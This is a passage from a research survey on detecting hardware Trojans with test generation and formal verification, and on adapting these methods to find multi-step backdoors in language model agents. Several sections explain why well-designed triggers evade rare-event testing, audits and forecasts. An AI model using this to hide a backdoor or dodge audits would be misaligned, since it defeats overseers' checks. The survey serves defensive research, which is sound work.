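The last column shows how much shorter the wait becomes when a tester makes each event ten times as likely. It is 10 times shorter if progress persists, about 320 times shorter if progress disappears after 20 turns, and 1,000 times shorter if the events must be consecutive. Steering tests toward rare events, as MERO does, therefore helps most against the triggers that random testing is least likely to activate, although the tester still has to guess which events matter.

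Hardware researchers study both persistent and fragile triggers. *TroPUF* (2026), a study of Trojans in circuits that serve as chip fingerprints, includes a counter that accumulates valid events and a state machine that needs three particular inputs in the correct order and resets if the sequence deviates. If any other input counts as a deviation, the state machine is the million-turn case.

### Searching for compatible signals

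MERO becomes much less effective when triggers use more signals. *Hardware Trojan Detection using Graph Neural Networks* (Yasaei, Chen and colleagues, 2022) notes that MERO fails on triggers with a probability below one in a million. A trigger that requires eight independent signals, each with a 10% chance of taking its rare value, has a probability of one in 100 million.

Lyu and Mishra found two causes when they ran MERO again. First, flipping single bits of random inputs was not enough to reach the rarest signals. In most of their circuits, some of these signals almost never took their rare values, while others did so far more than 1,000 times. Second, even making every signal take its rare value many times could be insufficient. In the circuit c5315, every rare signal did so at least 1,000 times, yet the tests activated only 50.6% of eight-signal triggers.

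TARMAC searches directly for rare signal values that can occur together. It uses a solver, a program that either finds an input satisfying a set of logical conditions or proves that none exists. TARMAC picks a rare signal at random and then tries to add others, keeping each one only if the solver confirms that a single input can produce all the chosen values together. When it can add no more, the solver supplies that input as a test. TARMAC then starts again from another random choice.

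In the five-input circuit, the largest compatible groups are {A, B, C}, {A, D} and {B, D}. The inputs 01000, 01100 and 11010 produce these groups, and together they activate every trigger made from the four signals. Lyu and Mishra prove that one test per group always covers every combinational trigger built from the listed signals, and that no smaller test set can do so.

A large circuit may have too many groups to list, so TARMAC samples them. Sampling works well when the groups are much larger than the trigger. A test that sets 200 rare signals to their rare values at once activates every trigger made of eight of those signals, about 55 trillion in total.

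Across nine circuits, TARMAC activated 93.1% of eight-signal triggers on average, while MERO activated 30.7% with the same number of tests. On a MIPS processor, the figures were 95.6% and 0.2%. Generating the tests for that processor took about 5.4 hours with TARMAC and 76 hours with MERO. Lyu and Mishra also tried to activate nine Trojans from a public collection, using tests generated only from the clean designs, and succeeded with eight.

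### Learning which tests to generate

Later researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. *Automated Test Generation for Hardware Trojan Detection using Reinforcement Learning* (Pan and Mishra, 2021) applies it to bit-flipping with a system called TGRL, which learns a probability of flipping each input bit. The reward rises with the number of rare values a test produces, and rises further for signals that are hard to set or hard to observe at an output. Pan and Mishra added this extra reward out of concern that rare signals and trigger signals are not always the same.

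On seven circuits, Pan and Mishra report average trigger coverage of 96.1% for TGRL, 81.6% for TARMAC and 25.0% for MERO. TGRL generated its tests about 6.5 times as fast as TARMAC, and its coverage varied less when they repeated the experiment.

Gohil and colleagues instead trained a program, DETERRENT, to build groups of compatible rare signals, which is closer to TARMAC's approach. DETERRENT adds one signal at a time and earns a reward equal to the square of the group's size. Squaring encourages it to keep adding signals as compatible ones become harder to find. It also rules out any signal known to be incompatible with one in the group. A solver then turns the largest groups into tests.

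DETERRENT activated an average of 95.8% of four-signal triggers in four circuits, compared with 86.5% for TGRL and 83.5% for TARMAC. Gohil and colleagues also report that it used 169 times fewer tests on average, but this average is misleading because two of the seven circuits had reductions of 663 and 514 times, while the other five had reductions of between 1.01 and 5.1 times. The larger reductions are also partly due to the setup, which gave TARMAC as many tests as TGRL rather than the number it needed. On c2670, TARMAC was given 5,306 tests and DETERRENT used 8. In Lyu and Mishra's own experiment, 200 TARMAC tests were enough for that circuit, which suggests a reduction closer to 25 times.

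Results for the same method can also differ sharply between papers. On s35932, Lyu and Mishra report that MERO activated every sampled trigger, while Pan and Mishra report that it activated 8.6%. TARMAC's large advantage over MERO appears in both papers and is fairly convincing, but the smaller differences among the newer methods are less certain.

All of these methods depend on a good guess about how the attacker chose the trigger. In *TroLL*, Liu, Jayasena and colleagues (2023) studied triggers that avoid the original design's rare signals. Such a trigger can still be extremely unlikely to occur, because it requires one specific combination of ordinary values. The researchers adapted the existing test generators to look for these triggers, but found only a limited improvement over random sampling, and the improvement shrank as the triggers became longer.

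### Which methods handle sequences?

Of these methods, only MERO was tested directly on sequential Trojans, and the test used counters. TARMAC assumes the tester can freely set every stored bit of the original design. Gohil and colleagues explain that DETERRENT and TGRL also assume full scan access for circuits with memory. Each method therefore looks for a single input and state that produce a rare combination, rather than a series of inputs.

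Liu and colleagues concentrate on combinational triggers, with the usual justification that scan access lets testers break a sequential trigger into a series of combinational ones. This argument depends on the Trojan keeping its progress between tests. If it resets when the expected event fails to appear, a tester could produce every event separately and never activate it.

Jayasena and Mishra's *Scalable Detection of Hardware Trojans using ATPG-based Activation of Rare Events* comes a little closer to handling sequences because it also targets rare branches, which are steps in a design's program-like description that seldom run. The method attaches a marker signal to each branch and sets it to 1 when the branch runs, so a standard factory test generator can target the branch like any other signal. The generator produces one test, then searches for a different one, and repeats this until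 it has N tests. This can activate individual steps of a chain repeatedly, but it doesn't arrange several steps in order.

Sequential triggers appear in recent benchmarks. *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (2025) includes a three-state trigger that fires only when the state machine follows a specific, rare path.

A newer approach tests a processor by running whole programs on it. *COVERT* (Hasan, Paria and colleagues, 2026) does this for a buyer who has neither the processor's internal design nor a trusted copy. It starts with an open-source processor that uses the same or a similar instruction set, and identifies that processor's rare internal events, such as an attempt to read memory at a misaligned address. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, then writes a program to cause each event. A simulator checks whether the program works, and any errors go back to the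 model for another attempt. The last step is to run the successful programs on the target processor.

They used two other open-source processors as stand-ins for purchased ones, and the programs triggered more than 80% of the rare events in each. In one of these processors, they also measured coverage of what they call sequential triggers, which ranged from about 60% in the part that fetches instructions to nearly 100% in the parts that decode instructions and do arithmetic. But they built these triggers through "joint activation of individual events" and report no test in which the events had to follow a strict order. Generated programs can therefore reach several rare events without access to the target's design, but the results do not show how often they would produce those events in the order that a Trojan requires.

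## Can tests of an agent be steered toward rare internal events?

MERO and its successors steer chip tests toward a circuit's rare nodes. To do the same for an agent, a tester would first need an equivalent of those nodes. No published experiment appears to have applied MERO, or any other hardware method aimed at sequential Trojans, to a language model agent. The transfer is therefore only a proposal, although evidence supports several of its parts, mostly from research on other problems.

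### What could replace a rare node?

In a language model, the closest thing to a circuit's internal signal is a neuron, which computes one number, its activation, for each token. The neuron adds a fixed pattern, scaled by its activation, to a running total that later layers use. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models that Dai and colleagues backdoored, has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, or about 459,000 in all. Anyone with the weights can record all their activations. But an activation can be any number, positive or negative, so the tester has to choose how large a value counts as "on". The number of possible combinations is also very large, with about 1.6 × 10^16 groups of three neurons.

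Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which for years made them look like poor units to study. Researchers turned instead to features, which are patterns of activation across many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a list of such patterns. Given the model's activations x, it computes a strength for each feature, f1 to fm, none of them negative, and rebuilds x from the features' patterns, d1 to dm:

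x̂ = b + f1·d1 + f2·d2 + … + fm·dm

Here b is a constant. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f1 + … + fm). The first term penalises a poor copy of x, and the second penalises the use of many features at once, so most strengths are zero on any given token. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied this to a one-layer language model and split its 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text.

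A feature that is zero on almost all text closely resembles a rare node. A chip tester takes the list of signals from the trusted design, so the list is complete, but an autoencoder learns features only from the text that someone runs through the model. If none of that text contains the first event of a trigger, nothing in training rewards a feature that means "the first event has happened", and the tester's list will probably omit it.

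Tool calls and memory entries are easier to count because they appear in the agent's logs, which a tester can read without the weights. If an agent has sent an email in only 3 of its last 10,000 sessions, the tester can treat sending an email as a rare event and write tasks that call for it. This would bring the tester close to the main program of Dai and colleagues, which passes through a memory record, a file read and a network request. Almost every memory entry is worded differently, so the tester has to group entries by kind before counting them, or they will all appear rare. Logged events can also come too late to help, because a suspicious tool call may be the payload itself.

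### Does covering more neurons find more faults?

Software testers have long measured what share of a program's lines their tests run. In 2017 Pei and colleagues proposed a similar measure for neural networks, neuron coverage, and a testing tool called DeepXplore. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose activation passes a chosen threshold on at least one test input. DeepXplore altered inputs both to raise this share and to make similar networks disagree. It found thousands of errors, but that doesn't show how much raising coverage contributed. In 2020 Harel-Canada and colleagues examined coverage more directly and found that pushing it up produced tests that found fewer defects, looked less natural and were more biased toward particular outputs.

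Zhou and colleagues reported at a 2025 software engineering conference that jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a language model's safety training, produce noticeably different neuron coverage from ordinary prompts. This helps a defender recognise an existing jailbreak, but it doesn't show that a tester will find an unknown jailbreak by targeting unused neurons, let alone an unknown trigger.

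Recent work has changed the view of how readable neurons are. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the best-known evidence for tangled neurons. Much of that evidence came from an older image model in which almost no neuron in the last layer was interpretable. When the model has later architectural improvements but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are interpretable. Cammarata calls the essay an informal working hypothesis. Its most quoted figure for language models is that about 90% of neurons have one main job when positive and negative activations are counted separately.

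*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B fires on two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds the word "John", for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

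A chip tester can use a solver to find an input that sets a chosen signal to 1. This step is hard to copy for language model agents, but readable neurons would help. If a neuron has a plain description, a language model could perhaps write a conversation to activate it, much as the language model in COVERT writes programs to cause rare processor events. The tester could also skip neurons whose function is obviously harmless.

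This might not scale. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. A backdoor's internal record that its first event has occurred might be just as spread out, with no single neuron to aim for. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, concluded that neurons are sparse, describable and predictable. But inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, points out that the sparsity figures came from one model, and measured 23 open models of 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons on each token to keep its predictions almost unchanged. The largest needed only 21.5%, but because it has far more neurons, this was about twenty times as many. A coverage method has to handle that many neurons, because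 their number determines how many combinations can occur.

The most direct evidence for using neurons in safety testing comes from comparing models rather than covering rare neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. This helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, including backdoors that researchers had planted for the purpose. The method needs a clean original and inspects neurons that training has changed.

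### Estimating how often a rare output occurs

A tester can also leave the internal events aside and ask how likely the model is to produce a particular bad output. If the answer is one in a billion, ordinary sampling will almost always return zero. Importance sampling gets round this by drawing inputs from a different distribution, q, in which the event is more common, and then correcting for the change:

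estimate = average of [p(x) / q(x)] × (1 if the event occurs, 0 if not)

where p(x) is the input's original probability. Suppose an event has a probability of one in a million under p, and q makes the inputs that cause it 10,000 times as common. In 10,000 draws from q the tester sees about 100 events. Each counts for 1/10,000, and the average comes out at one in a million. Ten thousand ordinary draws would have had a 99% chance of showing nothing.

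In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested methods for estimating how often a model's top choice for the next token is one particular token. They used models with one, two and four layers, defined eight input distributions, such as random English words or fragments of Python, and chose tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. To measure the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution. They then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

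Two of the methods search for inputs that cause the event. One uses gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would alter the output, to shift the probability of each input token separately. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, so it can detect the combined effect of two tokens. The random walk did better than the gradient method on the larger models. A third method, which doesn't search, splits each recorded activation into two parts, treats the parts as independent, and recombines them, turning n samples into n² artificial ones. Both search methods beat this recombination, which beat plain sampling.

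In a newer test on the same benchmark, Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that for the rarest tokens the search methods often fail to find any triggering input and estimate the probability as zero, which is the worst kind of error when looking for a backdoor. Their alternative, multilevel splitting, breaks one very rare event into a series of less rare ones. The program scores how close each sample is to the event, discards the low scorers, copies and varies the rest, and repeats. If a tenth of the samples survive each of nine rounds, the estimated probability is 10^-9.

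Splitting avoided many of the zero estimates and was less biased than recombination, which tends to overestimate. An overestimate may be preferable in a safety audit, and recombination performed better when Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates heavily. Their method also works on activations, and some of those it reaches may not correspond to any actual text. They tested no model larger than Wu and Hilton's four-layer model.

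Splitting could greatly shorten the search for a sequential trigger, but only if the tester can tell when an event has brought the backdoor closer to its payload. In the earlier example, three 1% events had to occur on consecutive turns, which took a million turns on average. A tester who could save the agent's state after each correct event and retry the next turn from there would need about 300 tries. However, a well-made backdoor behaves normally until the end, so the tester may not know that the first event was correct. If the score stays at zero until the payload appears, splitting has no basis for choosing which states to continue from.

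Wu and Hilton give the extreme example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Nobody has a practical way to find an input that produces a chosen hash, but the probability of any particular hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. A trigger that works like a password would be similarly hard to find, but estimating its probability would require some knowledge of how the model checks for it.

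Wu and Hilton also suggest a use close to backdoor detection. A tester would define an input distribution wide enough to give every possible deployment input a nonzero probability, and estimate whether the model ever does something catastrophic on it. Their experiments are far from this, because the input tokens were independent of one another, unlike those in real conversation, and the output was a single token.

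### Rare events in the agent's own output

Wu and Hilton's models always chose their most likely token, so only the input was random. A deployed agent usually samples its output, so it can do something rare on an input it has handled well many times. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, it responded harmfully at least once to 74% of them.

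To estimate such probabilities with less computation, they made an unsafe version of each model by adding a steering vector, a pattern that pushes activations toward harmful answers. They sampled from the unsafe version and corrected the result as above. The corrected estimates matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities of about one in 10,000. The estimates depended heavily on wording. For one question about spreading xenophobia, an ordinary paraphrase raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

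Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated the probabilities of rarer events by training small changes to the model's weights until the event became common. They tested more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, on models of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For one family of events with probabilities below 10^-7, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training included. The estimates are still rough, since on the smaller model, 95% of estimates for events this rare, made from 128 samples each, were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

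*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) steers the sampling with a score computed on the text. When Yang and colleagues ran this earlier method on their own events, it found none with a probability below about 10^-5.

Their method also needs a guide, but a looser one, which they call a surrogate. This is a quantity that varies even when the event hasn't happened, and raising it tends to make the event more likely. If the event is that an agent gains extra permissions and then deletes important data, a score for issuing a delete command would work, because the event can't happen without one. The surrogate may also favour some harmless runs, which only wastes samples. But it must not leave out any of the ways the event can happen, since the estimate may then be far too low with no sign that anything is wrong.

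A tester who suspects a particular payload could therefore write a surrogate without knowing the trigger. However, both methods keep the input fixed. If the conversation doesn't contain the trigger, a good backdoor has almost no chance of producing the payload, so an accurate estimate will be close to zero. Sampling the output helps most when the agent creates part of the trigger itself, as in the backdoor of Zhang and colleagues, where the cue is a word in the model's earlier answer. To cover the user's side of a conversation, Angell and colleagues propose adding a simulated user who responds to the model's messages. They tested only single requests to limit computation, and their method requires access to the model's weights.

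### Forecasting from the worst cases seen so far

Developers often want to know what will happen over many more requests than they can test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from each query's elicitation probability p, the chance that a sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert p to a score, −log(−log p), and find that among the worst queries this score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

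Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability p of 0.1%, and the worst in 1,000 has 1%. On the straight-line rule, −log p shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, so the forecast is about 4.6% for the worst query in 10,000 and 13% for the worst in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested four Anthropic models with generated requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all their settings for this task, 72% of forecasts were that accurate, and the method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases. A simpler statistical model underestimated it in 72% of cases.

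A backdoor is close to the worst case for this kind of forecast. The line works because the most dangerous queries in a large sample resemble those in a small sample but are more dangerous. A query that completes a trigger needn't resemble anything in the test set. Its elicitation probability could be 95% when every other query's is near zero, and nothing in the ten highest scores would indicate it. Jones and colleagues also assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution and leave changes in that distribution to later work, but an attacker who knows the trigger can choose the deployment queries.

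### Auditors that hold a conversation

Automated auditors come closest to testing an agent as people use it. One example is Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. A person writes a short description of a situation to explore. An auditor model then plays the user, invents the results of tool calls and adapts over many turns to what the target does. A judge model reads the transcripts and scores them for worrying behaviour. In Petri's first published trial, Anthropic ran 111 such descriptions against 14 leading models.

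The more likely an auditor makes each of the trigger's events, the more likely a conversation is to complete the sequence. In the earlier example, about one in 1,000 20-turn sessions completed the sequence of three 1% events, so 111 such conversations would have about a one in ten chance of completing it at least once. An auditor that raised each event's probability to 10% would complete it in about 32% of conversations.

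However, an auditor follows its instructions and its own idea of what looks suspicious. When asked, it will explore deception or tool misuse inventively, but it would have no reason to try an unknown sequence of ordinary events. Rare-node methods could help if the tester logged which tool calls, kinds of memory entry or features have seldom appeared in past audits and told the auditor to aim for those. This would adapt MERO fairly directly, and researchers could test it now on the published backdoors. For a backdoor that spans sessions, the audit would also have to preserve the agent's memory between sessions.

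### Covering every order

If the tester does know which events might matter, they still have to test them in different orders. Richard Kuhn and colleagues at NIST, the US standards institute, developed sequence covering arrays for software that has to cope with events in any order. A sequence covering array is a set of test runs that each contain every event once. Every ordering of any t events appears in at least one run, possibly with other events in between. For t = 2, two runs are enough for any number of events, one in any order and the other in the reverse order.

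If an agent has 20 possible events, such as calls to 20 different tools, and a trigger needs three of them in a fixed order, there are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ordered triples to test. A run through all 20 events covers 1,140 of them, one for each set of three events, so covering them all takes at least 6,840 / 1,140 = 6 runs. Six may not be enough, but the number stays manageable even if the events in each run are ordered at random. A random run has a one in six chance of containing any given triple in the right order, so 75 random runs will cover all 6,840 with a probability above 99%.

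The saving depends on the backdoor tolerating other events between the trigger events. If any wrong event resets its progress, a run tests only triples of consecutive events. A run of 20 events has 18 such triples, so the minimum rises to 6,840 / 18 = 380 runs. The difference grows quickly for longer triggers.

| Events in the trigger | Minimum runs if gaps are allowed | Minimum runs if any gap resets progress |
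|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 20 |
| 3 | 6 | 380 |
| 4 | 24 | 6,840 |
| 5 | 120 | 116,280 |

The bigger difficulty is choosing which events to put on the list. If the trigger uses three out of 1,000 possible events and the tester picks 20 at random, the chance that all three are on the list is about one in 146,000. If any of the three is missing, no arrangement of the other events will set off the backdoor. For a software program, the list comes from the manual, but a language model can react to any word, topic or file name, so the full list has no natural end. Tool calls are the exception, so a backdoor whose steps are all tool calls is the best target for this method.

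These tests also miss backdoors triggered by a count of events, because each run contains every event only once. Neither six runs nor 380 would supply the 500 exposures that the backdoor of Ding and colleagues needs. The tester also has to check the agent's log to confirm that the planned events happened, because an agent asked to use one tool may choose another.

### Triggers made of common parts

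The main objection to rare-node methods is that a rare combination need not have rare parts. If 40 independent yes-or-no conditions are each true half the time, all 40 are true together only about once in 10^12 trials (1 in 2^40), yet none of them would count as a rare node. More repetition hardly helps. By the formula behind MERO, tests that make every condition true 1,000 times should activate the full trigger about 2 × 10^-9 times on average.

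The hardware triggers of Liu and colleagues exploit the same weakness. It could be more serious in a language model, because ordinary conversation has an enormous number of common properties that a trigger could combine. *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (Amgain, Paria and colleagues, 2026) shows that a joint pattern across several activations can mark a trigger even when no single activation is unusual.

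The trigger sequence in Chain-of-Trigger begins with a rare string, which a tester might find by steering toward rare text. Ding and colleagues argue that delaying the backdoor's activation should let an attacker use everyday words, because the model can see them many times and still behave normally, though their own experiments used rare ones. If the trigger were an everyday word, the unusual event would be the number of times it was repeated.

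The objection doesn't apply equally to every sequential trigger. Suppose the 40 conditions have to come true in a fixed order, and the agent keeps its progress through any gap. Each takes two turns on average, so the whole trigger fires after about 80 turns and would show up in ordinary use. To stay hidden, a trigger made of common conditions has to require them all at once or reset when one fails, and the average wait is then on the order of a trillion turns. It is not clear that anyone could train a model to apply such an exact rule. None of the backdoors described earlier depends on 40 separate conditions, and several respond to conditions that are only partly met. For example, one of Wen and colleagues' length triggers sometimes fired just below its threshold. Partial responses like this can guide splitting or a surrogate toward the full trigger, even when none of the conditions is rare.

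## Can formal analysis rule out every triggering sequence?

A test shows only what an agent did on the histories someone tried. Formal analysis aims to prove that no history, or no history up to a certain length, leads to a forbidden behaviour. Chip designers can often get such a proof, but it is much harder to get one for the weights of a large language model. The ordinary software that connects a model to its tools is a more promising target.

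### Every sequence up to a fixed length

Bounded model checking is an automatic search of all behaviours of a system up to a fixed number of steps. Tripakis (2019), in *Formal Verification*, puts the question as whether the system can reach a "bad" state in at most n steps. The tester describes which states the system can start in (I), which steps it can take from one state to the next (T), and which states are bad (B). For a bound of k steps, these combine into one formula:

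I(s0) ∧ T(s0, s1) ∧ T(s1, s2) ∧ … ∧ T(sk−1, sk) ∧ [B(s0) ∨ … ∨ B(sk)]

Here ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". The formula contains k copies of T, one for each step, and leaves the inputs at every step open. A solver, like the one in TARMAC, searches for values that make the whole formula true. Any solution includes the inputs at each step, which together form a complete triggering sequence. If there is no solution, no sequence of k or fewer steps reaches a bad state.

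The 3-bit counter from the hardware example, which advances when a = 1 and b = 0, shows how much k matters. Suppose its payload appears the eighth time this condition holds, when the count is already 7. Let eₜ be 1 if the condition holds in cycle t and 0 otherwise, and let cₜ be the count after that cycle.

- The start condition is c0 = 0.
- In each step, ct = ct−1 + et, as long as the count is below 7.
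- The forbidden condition is that ct−1 = 7 and et = 1.

With a bound of 7, the count before the last cycle can be at most 6, so the solver proves that the payload cannot appear. With a bound of 8, there is exactly one solution, in which the event occurs in all eight cycles. The solver doesn't have to try all 4^8 = 65,536 input sequences of that length one at a time, because it can infer that a count of 7 after seven cycles requires the event in each cycle.

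The rarity of the event doesn't affect a solver's search, because a solver treats an input with a probability of one in a billion like any other. MERO and its successors, by contrast, have to make the unlikely event happen. The number of steps and the complexity of each one limit the solver's search.

### Results on chip designs

Rajendran, Dhandayuthapany and colleagues (2016) proposed using formal verification to check whether a design block bought from another company leaks secrets (*Formal Security Verification of Third Party Intellectual Property Cores for Information Leakage*). In the check described in a related New York University patent, *System, method and computer-accessible medium for security verification*, the tester makes two copies of an encryption circuit and gives them the same inputs, except that one bit of the secret key is 0 in the first copy and 1 in the second. A solver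 then looks for inputs that make the same output bit equal to the key bit in both copies. If it finds any, that output reveals the key bit.

The check found leaks in all ten infected designs for AES, a standard encryption method, in about 95 seconds each. Two designs for RSA, another encryption method, took about 2.5 seconds each. Two of the AES Trojans leaked all the time, so they did not test whether the check could find triggers.

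The patent also covers Trojans that corrupt data. The tester lists every legitimate way to change a register, which is a group of flip-flops that holds one value, such as a key. The solver then searches for a sequence that changes the register in any other way. One of the Trojans, in the AES-T800 benchmark, is triggered by four particular input blocks in consecutive cycles. The solver finds nothing at bound 3 but returns the four blocks at bound 4. Each block has 128 bits, so four random blocks would have a 1 in 2^512 chance of matching.

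Researchers at New York University report finding eight of nine data-corrupting Trojans this way. Finding them took from a hundredth of a second for a small microcontroller to 76 seconds for a processor. In one minute, the checker could cover 50 to 160 cycles, depending on the design. A factory test generator searching for the same violations reached 150 to 480 cycles. Some of these figures are hard to reconcile, because the processor's Trojans reportedly activate only after 100 instructions, while the checker covered only 50 to 60 cycles of that design in a minute.

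The ninth Trojan, in AES-T1200, triggers only after about 2^128 cycles, far beyond any bound the checker could reach. A chip running at a billion cycles a second would need about 10^22 years to count that high from zero, so the Trojan is a threat only if its counter can start close to the trigger value.

Checkers can also save work by using scan access. In *Hardware Trojan Detection using ATPG and Model Checking*, Cruz, Farahmandi and colleagues studied chips in which testers can set only some of the flip-flops directly. They let the solver choose those values freely, so it only had to work out how to bring the other flip-flops to the required values. If a chip has m settable flip-flops and n others, this cuts the number of states to search from 2^(m+n) to 2^n. A factory test generator then used the solver's answer to build a complete test.

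| Design | Flip-flops | Of these, not settable | Test generator alone | Model checking alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RS232-T800 | 58 | 32 | 0.06 s | 7.2 s | 0.12 s |
| RS232-T400 | 59 | 29 | 0.24 s | 1 hour | 0.52 s |
| AES-T1000 | 6,933 | 485 | 0.02 s | 86 s | 8.8 s |
| AES-T2000 | 7,108 | 640 | 0.90 s | 217 s | 22 s |
| Custom AES, 15 rounds | 5,889 | 883 | 8 hours | out of memory | 7.9 s |
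| Custom AES, 20 rounds | 7,809 | 547 | 8 hours | out of memory | 38 s |

The number of flip-flops in a design is a poor predictor of how hard the design is to check. Model checking alone took an hour on a design with 59 flip-flops and less than two minutes on one with 6,933. Cruz and colleagues built the two custom designs to expose the weaknesses of the separate methods, so the large gains on those designs are not typical. They give no bounds, but the unsettable flip-flops in the custom designs formed chains at most three deep, which suggests that short sequences were enough.

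Their method is also a search for suspicious behaviour rather than a proof that none exists. It first runs a chip design on random inputs for up to millions of cycles, then tries to produce tests that reach the branches that never ran. If it cannot produce a test for one of them, the tester learns nothing about whether the chip contains a Trojan.

### Getting past the bound

Clarke, Biere and colleagues (2001) list incompleteness as a disadvantage of bounded model checking. A search to bound 160 doesn't check step 161. For a finite system, some bound is always long enough, because the shortest route to any state never visits the same state twice. A circuit with 32 flip-flops has 2^32 states, about 4.3 billion, so a bound of 4.3 billion steps would be enough. No solver can handle that many copies of the circuit, one for each step. A far smaller bound may be enough, but the tester usually doesn't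 know what it is.

One practical answer is to reset the chip before it runs for more cycles than the analysis checked. Researchers at New York University estimate that a reset every few hundred cycles would reduce the chip's throughput by less than 1%. The reset must also clear the Trojan's stored state, which an attacker might try to prevent.

Induction can prove that a property holds throughout sequences of any length with two short checks. The tester shows that the property holds in every starting state, and that any single step from a state where it holds leads to another state where it holds.

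A true property can still fail the second check. Suppose a clean counter, also made of three flip-flops, counts from 0 to 5 and then returns to 0. The tester wants to prove that it never reaches 7. It starts at 0, so the first check passes. But the second check must consider every state other than 7, including 6, and from 6 one more event would lead to 7. The second check therefore fails, but this is a false alarm because the counter never reaches 6.

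The solution is to prove the stronger claim that the count never exceeds 5. This is true at the start. When the count is between 0 and 4, it rises by at most one, and when it is 5, it either stays there or returns to 0, so every step keeps the claim true. Such a claim is called an inductive invariant, and this one guarantees that the count never reaches 7. *Ensuring Trust Of Third-Party Hardware Design With Constrained Sequential Equivalence Checking* uses inductive invariants to discard impossible states when searching for malicious changes in a purchased design. The method either shows that no such change affects the design's function or returns a small group of suspicious signals.

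### Starting from any stored state

Duque Antón, Müller and colleagues at Kaiserslautern (2023) avoid the bound in *A Golden-Free Formal Method for Trojan Detection in Non-Interfering Accelerators* by using a symbolic starting state, which lets the solver assign any values to the flip-flops. Earlier inputs can affect a circuit's later behaviour only through its stored values, so a proof for every possible set of stored values covers every possible history.

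The solver compares two copies of the same design. Both receive the same inputs from the first cycle, but their stored values can differ. For the 3-bit counter, the solver can start one copy at 7 and the other at 0. When a = 1 and b = 0, the signal S is wrong in the first copy and right in the second. The solver can therefore expose the Trojan in one step, even if the counter needed 2^128 events to trigger it.

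The comparison requires a circuit whose result for each input should be independent of all other inputs, which Duque Antón and colleagues call a non-interfering circuit. Many encryption circuits meet this condition, because the encryption of one block shouldn't depend on the block before it. The comparison doesn't require a trusted reference, which chip designers call a golden model.

The method keeps each proof small by following the inputs through the circuit one cycle at a time. The solver first proves that every signal the inputs can reach in one cycle is the same in both copies of the circuit. It then assumes that these signals agree and proves the same for the signals reached in the next cycle, and so on until there are no new signals. Finally, the method lists any signals that the inputs never reach, because a Trojan can count events without affecting the main computation. This step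 caught one Trojan that counts encryptions and then drains the battery.

The method detected the Trojans in all 28 encryption designs in the main experiment. Each property took between one and three seconds to check and used less than 1 GB of memory. One Trojan is triggered by four particular input blocks in a fixed order. Another is a version of AES-T1200 that leaks the key through the chip's power use. The Trojan that bounded model checking failed to detect had the same kind of very long trigger but a different payload, so the comparison is useful but inexact.

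Because the solver can choose any stored values, it can also raise false alarms. It may pick a combination that the real chip never reaches, as with the count of 6, or a harmless register may hold a value left over from an earlier computation. The clean AES designs produced no false alarms, the RSA designs produced two, and a serial-port controller produced three. When an alarm looks harmless, the engineer can add an assumption that the register has the same value in both copies and run the proof again.

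A wrong assumption of this kind can hide a Trojan. If the engineer mistakes the Trojan's own counter for a harmless register, both copies will start with the same count and produce the payload together, so the proof will succeed even though the Trojan is present.

Working out which states the chip can reach can also reduce false alarms. *A Symbolic Approach to Detecting Hardware Trojans Triggered by Don't Care Transitions* (2021) does this for Trojans triggered by "don't care" transitions in a state machine. It translates the chip into C++ and runs it with symbols in place of fixed input values, so a single run covers many inputs.

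The two-copy comparison is also incomplete. It misses combinational Trojans because they fire in both copies at once and so produce no difference. Duque Antón and colleagues left three benchmarks with such Trojans out of their experiment.

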